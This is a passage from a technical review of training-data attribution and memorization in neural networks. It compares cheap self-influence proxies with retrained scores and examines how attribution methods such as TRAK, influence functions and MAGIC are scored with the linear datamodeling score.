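Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, replace the linear function with a kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new subset from the results for similar subsets. On CIFAR-10, the kernel regression's prediction error was less than a quarter of the linear model's. But in a simple two-class problem where the effects were nearly additive, the linear weights already had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of leave-one-out retraining.

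Their analysis also relates interactions to the gap between subsampled and leave-one-out influence. If only pairs of examples interact, an example's regression weight is roughly its effect in the full dataset minus (1 − α) times the sum of its interactions with the other examples. For two copies of an example at α = 1/2, the effect in the full dataset is 0 and the interaction is −1, because each copy adds nothing when the other is present. The weight is then 0 − (1/2)(−1) = 0.5, which matches the subsampled influence.

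Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, tested a more extreme case. They divided the training data into 24 groups and trained small language models on subsets of those groups. Answering a question required combining several relations, and a model could learn the same relation from different groups. With 512 training subsets, a linear datamodel left 69% of the variance unexplained, and doubling the number of subsets reduced this only to 67%. The error therefore came mainly from the linear form, not from having too few models. Their method, which represents interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters, left 7% unexplained with 1,024 subsets.

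Heidari and colleagues designed that task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on sport and music examples, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance, compared with 67% for a single one of their models. Adding only pairwise terms to the linear datamodel gave 57%.

Better predictions also don't necessarily lead to much better influence estimates. On a news-classification task, the best nonlinear model tested reduced the median error in estimated Banzhaf values by only 4% compared with the linear datamodel, and the pairwise model increased it by 18%. Banzhaf values are average influences, so they depend only on the first-order coefficients, which a linear regression already estimates.

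## How well do cheap self-influence scores agree with the retrained ones?

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang released their self-influence scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to help others find proxies, which are scores that approximate self-influence with much less computation. Anyone with a new proxy can compute it for every training image and correlate the results with the published scores, without training thousands of models.

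The reported agreement ranges from a correlation of 0.08 to a cosine similarity of 0.82. These figures are hard to compare because the tests measure agreement differently. Many of the proxies also measure how hard an image is to learn. On CIFAR-100 this is almost the same as self-influence, but it may not be on other datasets.

### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang were the first to compare a proxy with the retrained scores. Their proxy retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100. This was 720 times faster than retraining whole networks, enough to cut 16,000 processor-hours to about 22, but it found only 38 memorized images, while retraining whole networks found 18,099.

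The last layer had more than 200,000 parameters, enough to memorize examples. But the fixed layers had already learned to give the bee photographed from straight ahead a representation (the list of numbers that the last layer receives) close to those of ordinary bees. A new last layer trained only on the ordinary bees will therefore classify this bee correctly too, so the bee's estimated self-influence is close to zero.

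The shortcut was also poor at finding train-test influence. It produced 457 pairs with an estimated influence of at least 0.15, but the two images in most of these pairs did not look alike.

### Loss curvature

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed a score that comes from a single training run. It measures how sharply the loss bends when the pixels of a training image change slightly:

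1. Raise or lower every pixel value by 0.001, choosing the direction at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, before and after the change.
3. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Average the result over ten random patterns and over all epochs (passes through the training data).

The average is approximately proportional to the sum of all the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It should be high for memorized images because a network has to bend its decision boundary to fit an image surrounded by images of other classes.

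Averaging over epochs matters because curvature rises early in training and then falls. Once the network classifies an image correctly, further training mostly increases its confidence, and the loss becomes flat even around memorized images.

Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity with the published scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. For the images with the highest published scores (5,000 in CIFAR-100 and 50,000 in ImageNet), the similarity was 0.90 and 0.87. The networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Without it, the similarity on the full datasets fell to 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.66 for ImageNet.

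Part of the disagreement came from duplicate images with conflicting labels. When models were trained without weight decay, such duplicates made up 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. These duplicates do not stand out in the published scores. Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang did not train their models long enough to memorize everything, and that duplicates make the scores less reliable.

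A simpler explanation follows from the definition of self-influence. Suppose the same photograph appears twice, once labelled "girl" and once "baby". A network gives both copies the same answer, so after training on both it matches each label about half the time. If one copy is removed, the network learns the remaining label and no longer matches the removed one. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out self-influence of about 0.5, and a similar calculation for α = 0.7 gives about the same value. That is high, but far from the top of the ranking. Curvature is better at finding this kind of labelling error because it measures something other than self-influence.

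### Why cosine similarity exaggerates agreement

Curvature and self-influence scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, because curvature is never negative and self-influence scores almost never are. Garg and colleagues consider their cosine similarities high because the vectors they compare have 50,000 entries for CIFAR-100 and more than 1.2 million for ImageNet. That reasoning would hold if the entries were centred on zero, since two unrelated vectors of that length would then have a cosine similarity close to 0.

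The cosine similarity of two sets of scores a and b is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √((a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …))

If the scores a and b are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average square of each score is 1/3. Their cosine similarity is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, although neither score gives any information about the other.

More generally, let r be the Pearson correlation, and let c be each score's standard deviation divided by its mean. If c is the same for both scores,

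cosine similarity = (1 + r·c²) / (1 + c²)

The same cosine similarity can therefore correspond to very different correlations:

| Standard deviation ÷ mean (c) | Cosine similarity if unrelated | Correlation implied by 0.82 | Correlation implied by 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (evenly spread from 0) | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The published CIFAR-100 scores have two peaks, so their spread is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first. Loss curvature therefore seems to be related to self-influence, but the correlation is likely well below 0.82.

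A useless proxy that gives every CIFAR-100 image the same score would still do fairly well on cosine similarity. Its similarity with the reference is the mean of the reference scores divided by the square root of their mean square. Because the reference scores lie between 0 and 1, their mean square is no larger than their mean, so the similarity is at least the square root of the mean. The mean is about 0.28, so the similarity is at least about 0.53.

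The figures for the most memorized images are even weaker evidence. If the top tenth of the published scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, they are nearly constant, and the cosine similarity depends almost entirely on how much the curvature values vary. Curvature values unrelated to the scores would reach a similarity of 0.90 if their standard deviation were about half their mean.

A correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the means first. A rank correlation also handles differences in scale. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that each proxy has its own scale, so the raw values are not comparable.

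### Scores recorded during training

Several proxies rely on the tendency of networks to learn typical examples early and unusual ones late. Kozal and colleagues record the training iteration from which a network always gets an example right. They check an example only when it comes up in a training batch, so the score adds almost no computation.

On CIFAR-100, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 and a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with self-influence. The self-influence estimates came from 250 networks retrained for the same study, not from the published scores. This removes differences in training procedure, but it also means these correlations are not directly comparable with results for other proxies.

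They also compared the score with single-run leave-one-out results for 150 images and call the correlation moderate. They nevertheless argue that the score is a reasonable approximation, because it correlates with the retrained estimates, which in turn correlate with the leave-one-out results. But those two correlations do not guarantee a strong one between the score and the leave-one-out results. If A and B have a correlation of 0.81, and B and C have one of 0.76, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from 0.23 to almost 1. Noise in the single-run results may explain some of the weaker agreement, but the 0.83 does not establish how well the score approximates leave-one-out results.

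Three other proxies did much worse than the retrained estimates on the same 150 images. One was an image's distance from the centre of its class in the network's representation. The other two measured how much an image must be altered to change the network's prediction.

*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) compared several proxies by their rank correlation with self-influence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Among those recorded throughout training, the best were the network's confidence on an example and whether it got the example right. The paper also tested holdout retraining, which trains a finished network further on held-out data and measures how much its outputs on the original training examples change. Its correlations were only 0.67 and 0.62 in the two settings tested, but it took 16% and 3% of the time needed to train the model from scratch. It also works without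 any records from the original training.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, score each example by adding up its loss over all of training. Training computes these losses anyway, so the score requires almost no extra computation, and they report that it takes 10,000 times less computation than retraining. They describe its similarity to retrained memorization scores as "remarkable". *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* proposes a similar score, which accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

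Ravikumar and colleagues also prove a theoretical link, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) describes as a bound on memorization in terms of accumulated loss. An upper bound like this can show that an example with a low total loss is not memorized, but it can't confirm memorization when the total loss is high.

### Scores from one finished network

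The method in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* needs only the outputs of one trained network. It treats each image's logits as a point and measures how well the other points cover it.

The similarity of two points at distance d is e^(−td), where t sets the scale. The method gives each point in a set a weight, chosen so that the weighted similarities add up to exactly 1 at every point in the set. Points in a dense cluster get smaller weights than isolated points because their sums include many close neighbours. The magnitude potential of an image is the sum of its weighted similarities to a set of other images. The proxy is the potential from the image's own class divided by the potential from all classes. A low ratio means that other classes contribute more to the potential than the image's own class does, so the image should have high self-influence.

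The paper tested this ratio and four simpler scores against the published CIFAR-100 scores, using a ResNet50 that fitted all of its training data. The last column gives the overlap between the 500 images each score ranks as most memorized and the 500 with the highest published self-influence. Choosing 500 images at random would give an overlap of about five images.

| Score | Rank correlation (ignoring sign) | Overlap in top 500 |
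|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.507 | 19 |
| Loss | 0.507 | 19 |
| Margin | 0.655 | 18 |
| Entropy (spread of the predicted probabilities) | 0.661 | 19 |
| Magnitude-potential ratio, t = 0.05 | 0.620 | 60 |
| Magnitude-potential ratio, t = 0.20 | 0.763 | 88 |

The first two rows agree because they use the same ranking. When a network classifies every training image correctly, its highest predicted probability is the probability of the correct class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

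The two top-500 lists share only 88 images, whereas the scores' rank correlation of 0.763 would give an overlap of about 170 if they followed a joint normal distribution. Near-ties at the top of the reference may explain some of the gap. If 2,500 images had true self-influences so close to 1 that only noise determined their order, even a proxy that identified all 2,500 would share only about 100 of its top 500 with the published list.

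Ties are a less convincing explanation for the margin, which has a correlation of 0.655 but an overlap of only 18. A network that fits all its training data can be confident about memorized images too, so confidence at the end of training is a poor guide to which images are most memorized. The moderate correlation probably comes from the rest of the dataset. For finding a short list of memorized examples, the overlap therefore matters as well as the correlation.

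### Turn-over dropout

Unlike the proxies above, turn-over dropout tries to estimate how a model would behave both with and without an example. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) adapted it from earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues.

Each training example gets its own fixed mask, which divides the network into two parts. Whenever the example is used in training, the mask switches off one part, and only the other learns from it. After training, the part that never learned from the example is used in place of a model trained without it, and the other part in place of a model trained with it. The example's estimated self-influence is the difference between the two parts' losses on it. Since every example has a different mask, one training run gives estimates for the whole dataset.

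Liu and colleagues found plausible scores on MNIST. Most digits scored low and a few scored high, and when the researchers gave 20,000 images random labels, those images scored much higher. The method can therefore detect mislabeled images, as many measures of difficulty can, but this result does not show how closely its scores match those from retraining.

The two parts are also not fully independent. Suppose a mask keeps part B from learning from the odd bee. Other training images have different masks, so they use units from both A and B at once. What B learns from them depends on the state of A, which has learned from the odd bee. Some information about the odd bee can therefore reach B indirectly, much as it reached the last-layer models through the fixed layers, although the effect should be weaker here. The estimate also describes partial networks rather than the full network people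 normally use.

### Gradient-based self-influence

Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK can all estimate self-influence if the training example is also the query. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, accepts any correctly applied influence method as a valid way to estimate memorization.

Researchers have used all three methods to measure memorization. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses influence functions for language tasks. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) uses TracIn, here computed by summing an example's squared gradients over ten checkpoints. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) uses TRAK to compare common and rare groups of bird photographs. The case for reading these scores as memorization rests mainly on their definitions. There is much less direct evidence that they agree with retrained scores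 than there is for loss curvature.

There are reasons to expect influence functions to agree poorly with the retrained scores. Besides the lack of convexity, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, points to errors in estimating the matrix of second derivatives.

Linear regression reveals a further problem, which remains even when that matrix is exact. Let u be the error on an example when the model trains without it. Let ℓ be the example's leverage, which is how far the model's prediction for the example moves when its label moves by one unit. Training on the example shrinks the error from u to (1 − ℓ)u, so

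- the true effect on the prediction is ℓu
- the influence-function estimate is ℓ(1 − ℓ)u

The estimate is close to the true effect when ℓ is small. As ℓ approaches 1, meaning the model fits the example entirely by memorizing it, the true effect approaches u but the estimate approaches zero. With u = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.9999, the true effect is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.00009. An ordinary example with u = 0.05 and ℓ = 0.01 gets an estimate of about 0.0005, so influence functions would rank it above the memorized one.

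Deep networks fit memorized examples almost perfectly by the end of training, so the gradients on those examples are tiny. TracIn is less affected by this because it includes earlier checkpoints, where the loss on those examples is still high. Its self-influence therefore probably behaves much like the loss accumulated over training.

### A measure of memorization that does not correlate

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* measures memorization differently. It gives each image a random label in addition to its real one and trains an extra output layer to predict the random label, while the rest of the network learns only the real task. Because the random label is unrelated to what the image shows, the extra layer can predict it only if the network's representation contains details specific to that image.

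The paper averaged each CIFAR-100 image's random-label accuracy over 50 training runs and found a Pearson correlation of only 0.08 with self-influence. Noise in random-label accuracy cannot explain this low correlation, because independent estimates of it correlated at about 0.9 with each other.

The paper treats self-influence as a measure of generalisation. It explains that random-label accuracy instead measures whether the network has stored details of an image, useful or not. For example, if two similar images can substitute for each other, neither has a high self-influence, but the network may still store both in detail.

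Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment suggests another reason. When a network memorizes the label of the odd bee, it moves the picture's representation close to those of other bees. Predicting the picture's random label requires telling it apart from those bees, and memorizing its original label doesn't make that easier.

The paper also takes the low correlation as support for its hypothesis that less memorization does not necessarily mean better generalization. The correlation alone is weak support, since it shows only that the two scores measure different things. The paper's experiments with a memorization penalty, which helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, are more direct evidence.

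### Influence or difficulty?

On CIFAR-100, an example's self-influence is roughly one minus the accuracy that models trained without the example achieve on it. That accuracy measures how easy the example is to learn. Feldman and Zhang point out that Jiang and colleagues independently developed the same measure and called it the consistency score.

A perfect measure of difficulty would therefore correlate almost perfectly with self-influence on CIFAR-100, so a high correlation there cannot show whether a proxy measures influence or difficulty.

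The approximate scores disagree with the retrained ones when a model fails on an example even after training on it. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that models get it right 10% of the time after training on it and 2% of the time otherwise. Its self-influence is only 0.08, but its loss is high throughout training, so accumulated loss would rank it among the most memorized images. In Kozal and colleagues' method, an example that the network never learns has an infinite score, and they exclude such examples when selecting the most memorized ones.

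Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, ran into this problem with real data. They trained networks to detect tumours in images of prostate tissue and wanted to know how much the networks memorized. They ranked the training images by difficulty, combining measures such as how late the network learned an image and how often it forgot it. Then they removed the hardest 5%, retrained, and compared accuracy on those images before and after. Accuracy fell, so the networks had memorized some of them. But accuracy had been low even with the images in the training set, because Oh and colleagues stopped training before the loss reached zero, so many of the hardest images were never memorized.

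Difficulty can also depend on features that have little to do with the label. Fazla and Hashemi study Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. Networks learn the background before the bird, so a common land bird photographed over water can have a higher loss than an unusual one photographed over land. Fazla and Hashemi prove for a simplified model that, early in training, the background alone determines whether an image's loss is above or below that of random guessing.

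This is a serious problem for someone who wants to find unusual birds, but it doesn't necessarily make loss a bad proxy for self-influence. Models trained without the land bird over water may well misclassify it because of its background, and then its self-influence is high too.

A more informative test would use networks that fit only part of their training data and compute the reference by retraining those same networks. Scores that track influence should still agree with the reference, while scores that track difficulty should be high for examples the networks never learn.

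### Matching the conditions

The published scores are specific to the network and training procedure used to compute them. Garg and colleagues computed curvature with ResNet18, while the published scores come from ResNet50. Even if curvature matched retrained ResNet18 scores perfectly, it would agree with the published scores only as well as those ResNet18 scores do. This mismatch makes curvature look like a somewhat worse proxy than it is, though the effect may be small, since Feldman and Zhang found strong overlap between architectures.

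Tuning, by contrast, can raise the measured agreement. Garg and colleagues chose the size of their pixel changes by comparing the results with the published scores. The magnitude-potential ratio also depends on a setting, t, and its correlations ranged from 0.620 to 0.763 across the five values tested. With 50,000 images and only one number to tune, chance is unlikely to have inflated the best results much. But someone with a new dataset has no published scores to tune against and may choose a worse setting.

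The subsample-and-retrain estimator with only a few models is a natural baseline for any proxy. Suppose self-influences on CIFAR-100 have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and models always fit the images they train on. Estimates from 20 models at α = 0.7 would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the true scores, and estimates from 12 models would reach about 0.84. Computing loss curvature with ten random patterns requires eleven extra gradients per image in every epoch, so one run with curvature takes roughly as much computation as twelve ordinary runs.

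For small images, retraining a few models is therefore often the better choice. At the speed Ilyas and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, training 20 models would take less than ten minutes. On ImageNet, it would take about 8,000 processor-hours by Feldman and Zhang's timings, so a proxy that requires no computation beyond a single training run is much more attractive.

Some recent work applies proxies to models that have no retrained reference. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It defines the memorization of a training image as how much less likely the model would be to generate that image if it had not trained on it. The paper finds that average curvature tracks the frequency of memorized outputs during training. This could help decide when to stop training, but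 it does not show that curvature can identify which images a model has memorized.

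## How are train-test attribution methods scored by retraining?

Researchers can check self-influence proxies against published scores. Train-test influence is harder to check this way because each CIFAR-100 query has 50,000 influences, one per training example, and nearly all are too small to estimate.

So most researchers instead train models on new random subsets of the data and test whether a method's scores predict how those models behave on the query. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023. The best gradient-based methods now score much higher on the LDS than the subsample-and-retrain estimator does with the number of models that most groups could train.

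### Comparing influences or predicting outputs

Suppose the true influences of ordinary training images on a query had a standard deviation of 0.001. Estimates from 4,000 models can have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.017, so even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the estimates. All real methods would fall between 0 and 0.06, and a reader could not tell that 0.06 was the maximum.

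Park and colleagues compared attribution methods on CIFAR-10, using datamodel weights as the reference. They included only training images with a nonzero weight, which excludes much of the noise. Over 1,000 test images, the average rank correlation with the datamodel weights was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.19 for TRAK with 20 models, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. The comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.26 and 1 is due to errors in TRAK and how much to errors in the datamodels.

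Predicting outputs avoids the problem because an output, unlike an influence, can be observed directly. Each trained model gives an output for every query, and comparing that output with its prediction tests the scores of thousands of training examples at once. The test's precision depends on the number of subsets, not on n. With 100 subsets, the rank correlation for one query has a standard deviation of about 0.1 if the scores are worthless, and averaging over many queries reduces this noise. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough. Estimating the influences themselves precisely enough to be useful could take millions of models.

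### The linear datamodeling score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each with αn examples.
2. Train R models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in the subset. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the M predictions and the M average outputs.
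5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same models, and average the correlations.

An invented case has six training examples, subsets of three, and one query. A method gives the training examples scores of 0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. The output is the margin, averaged over several seeds.

| Subset | Examples | Prediction | Average margin | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
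| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3, 4, 6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1, 5, 6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for four of the subsets, so the squared differences add up to 4. With no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Five subsets are too few for a real evaluation, because worthless scores would still give a correlation of at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen.

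Multiplying every attribution score by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.8, because the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. A method can therefore have a high LDS even if it gets the size of an effect badly wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and of one version of influence functions were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses.

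Adding the same constant to every score also does not change the test result, since every subset has the same number of examples. The subsample-and-retrain estimates sum to zero, but this therefore does not lower the estimator's result in this test.

Park and colleagues set α = 0.5, M = 100 and R = 5, which requires training 500 models, and averaged the scores over 2,000 queries. Later studies mostly keep the same α and M, including *LoRIF* and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Bae, Lin and colleagues chose R according to how long a model took to train, using 5 seeds for language tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for small tabular datasets. Their reference models for one task and one value of α took up to 210 hours of processor time.

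Setting α = 0.5 tests scores on models trained on half the data, but users usually care about the full dataset. Park and colleagues checked part of this gap on a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs. They computed TRAK scores from models trained on 50% of the data and tested them on subsets containing 75%. The scores remained predictive, and mostly for the same queries. Bae and colleagues found that every method's correlation dropped sharply in the much harsher test of removing a single example.

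The reference models can be reused for new queries, as Feldman and Zhang's can, and testing another method requires only that method's scores. Vary and colleagues have released outputs from 12,000 CIFAR-10 networks (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and from 8,000 models for each of two language tasks.

### Retraining as the reference and as a method under test

In these evaluations, some retrained models supply the outputs that every method has to predict, and others supply the data for two of the methods under test, the subsample-and-retrain estimator and datamodels. The two groups must be separate because a datamodel can overfit the training runs it is fitted to.

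Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for this test. The regression fits scores so that their sums match the outputs of models trained on random subsets, and the LDS measures almost exactly this match. With enough models, a datamodel should therefore do about as well as any set of scores can, but in practice the number of models limits how well it does.

The earlier formula for a difference of means implies that, even with no training noise and perfectly additive effects (s = 1), the correlation at α = 0.5 cannot exceed

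1/√(1 + n/T)

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, this ceiling is 0.10 for 500 models, 0.30 for 5,000 and 0.71 for 50,000. Averaging the reference outputs over more seeds cannot raise it, because the errors are in the scores. LASSO can exceed it but also needs thousands of models.

### TRAK and datamodels in 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels on image and language tasks. In QNLI, the question-answering task, a fine-tuned language model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Times are in minutes on one graphics processor and include training the models.

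| Dataset | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TRAK LDS | Datamodel models | Datamodel minutes | Datamodel LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK scored higher in every row and took 125 to 275 times less computation. On ImageNet, the datamodels took a year of processor time and TRAK took two days. Datamodels can reach higher scores than these, however. Park and colleagues trained up to 300,000 models for CIFAR-10, and note that retraining methods can overtake TRAK with more computation.

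With the same computing time, retraining would do far worse than the table suggests. Each model trained for the CIFAR-10 datamodels took half a minute, so only about 40 could be trained in the 20 minutes that TRAK needed. With 40 models, a difference of means cannot have a correlation above 0.03.

The two kinds of method also improve at different rates as models are added. While T is much smaller than n, a difference of means needs about four times as many models to double its correlation. TRAK is useful with just one model and soon levels off. On the cats and dogs, its LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.271 with 20 models and 0.355 with 100, even though the gradients were compressed more heavily with 100.

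TRAK does not need 100 separate training runs for that last result. Taking 20 checkpoints from each of five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, and taking ten from each of ten runs gave 0.350. TRAK can also use partly trained networks. With even heavier compression, stopping all 100 networks after 10 epochs instead of 25 lowered the LDS only from 0.308 to 0.265.

The other gradient-based methods scored poorly in 2023. TracIn scored at most 0.077 on the four datasets. Influence functions scored 0.037 on CIFAR-10, after an estimated 20,000 minutes of computation. But Park and colleagues applied influence functions only to the network's last layer, as Koh and Liang had done, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. The result is therefore better evidence about the software available at the time than about influence functions in general.

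### Better influence functions

The hard part of computing an influence function is multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse of H, the curvature matrix. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. EK-FAC, a method first developed for optimisation, approximates H one layer at a time in a form that is easy to invert. This lets influence functions cover nearly all of a network's layers.

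Bae and colleagues compared EK-FAC influence functions with other methods on a small network trained on about 6,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. They also tested their own method, SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. This lets it approximate differentiating through all of training using about six saved checkpoints.

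| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The subsample-and-retrain estimator reached 0.11 with 512 models. It therefore scored about a third as high as influence functions computed from a single model.

We can learn little from this result about how good a reference retraining is. With 512 models and about 6,000 training images, the ceiling for a difference of means is about 0.28, below the 0.30 for influence functions from one model. The estimator would have scored lower even if training had no noise and the examples' effects were perfectly additive. With ten models, the ceiling would be 0.04.

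Averaging over ten models helps some methods much more than others. Vary and colleagues show that the correlation for an average over E models is proportional to 1/√(1 + c/E), where c measures the random variation in a method's predictions relative to their signal. Applying this formula to the table suggests that, as more models are averaged, the correlation would level off just under 0.5 for EK-FAC influence functions and at about 0.54 for SOURCE. The remaining error would come from the methods' approximations or from noise in the reference.

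SOURCE has a larger advantage when training does not match the assumptions behind influence functions. Bae and colleagues tested networks stopped after three epochs and networks trained first on one dataset and then on another. On these networks, SOURCE usually scored higher with one model than the other methods did with ten. Its main weakness was CIFAR-10, where it did not score best when every method used ten models.

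Wang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty on CIFAR-10 to the extra simplifying assumptions EK-FAC makes for convolutional layers, which are common in image networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it step by step. Each step multiplies the current answer by the curvature measured on a random batch, compares the product with the query's gradient, and uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. It usually settles within 200 steps.

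With ASTRA, influence functions averaged over several models had an LDS of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Single models reached about 0.5 on many of the datasets tested. The improvement came largely from directions in which the loss curves only slightly. Older iterative solvers take thousands of steps to get these directions right, and suppress them if stopped early.

The LDS of influence functions on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.037 in 2023 to about 0.6 in 2025, with essentially the same formula. The evaluations differ in details, and part of the gain comes from averaging over models, but most of the early failure came from how the formula was computed. At an LDS of 0.6, the predicted ranks still account for only about 36% of the variance in the actual ranks.

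### Scores close to 1

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on a two-billion-parameter language model. It does unrolled differentiation exactly, working backwards through training to cover all training examples at once. In the same tests, the better of TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than guessing on the language model.

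These scores are not comparable with those from the usual test, which removes half the training data and averages over seeds. For these scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed just 1% of the data and tested single-model attribution, with a fixed seed. A linear approximation works very well when little data is removed but gets worse as more is removed, and the LDS of MAGIC fell when they removed more, up to 20%.

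The fixed seed also puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because TRAK and influence functions averaged over models estimate an average effect, while this test measures the effect on one particular training run. MAGIC could also estimate average effects by repeating the calculation for many seeds, but this would take proportionally more compute.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, provide a matched comparison that uses Ilyas and Engstrom's setup for fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. With 50 queries and 400 retrained models, the scores were:

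| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, which compresses the gradients | 0.184 |

The order matches the amount of approximation in each method, but the values depend heavily on the test. Vary and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and measured 0.464 for EK-FAC influence functions, with ten models, half of the data and five seeds per subset. That is 1.8 times the 0.257 in the table. A reader can compare methods within one study, but can't tell which method is better from a score of 0.46 in one paper and 0.39 in another.

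MAGIC also requires a lot of computation when there are many queries. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. For one query, this is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, which is enough to fit datamodels for all of those images. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to avoid a separate computation for each query by recovering the derivatives for many queries together.

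### Which of TRAK's approximations cause error?

TRAK combines three approximations: a linear model of the network, a random projection of each gradient from d numbers (one per parameter) to k, and a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the error from each one can be when the dataset and the model are both large.

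They consider one extreme case in which the query is the training example itself, so the influence should be large, and another in which the query is unrelated to the training data. The table gives orders of magnitude and omits slowly growing factors. The letter b stands for the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much larger than 1.

| | Query is the training example | Unrelated query |
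|---|---|---|
| True influence | b²/n | b/n |
| Error from the linear approximation | b²/n | b/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | b²/n^1.5 | b/n^1.5 |
| Size of the score after compression | (b²/n) × (k/d) | (b/n) × √(k/d) |

The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller than the influence by a factor of √n, so it hardly matters. The error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence itself. Compression also causes large errors because it shrinks the scores, especially the large ones.

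Suppose b = 100 and TRAK keeps 1% of the dimensions (k/d = 0.01). The true influence in the first case is about 100 times as large as in the second. Compression divides the larger score by 100 and the smaller one by 10, so the ratio falls to 10. Two examples with similar influence can easily swap ranks, but a very influential example should still stand out from an unrelated one. Consistent with this, Tong and colleagues found in their experiments that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking.

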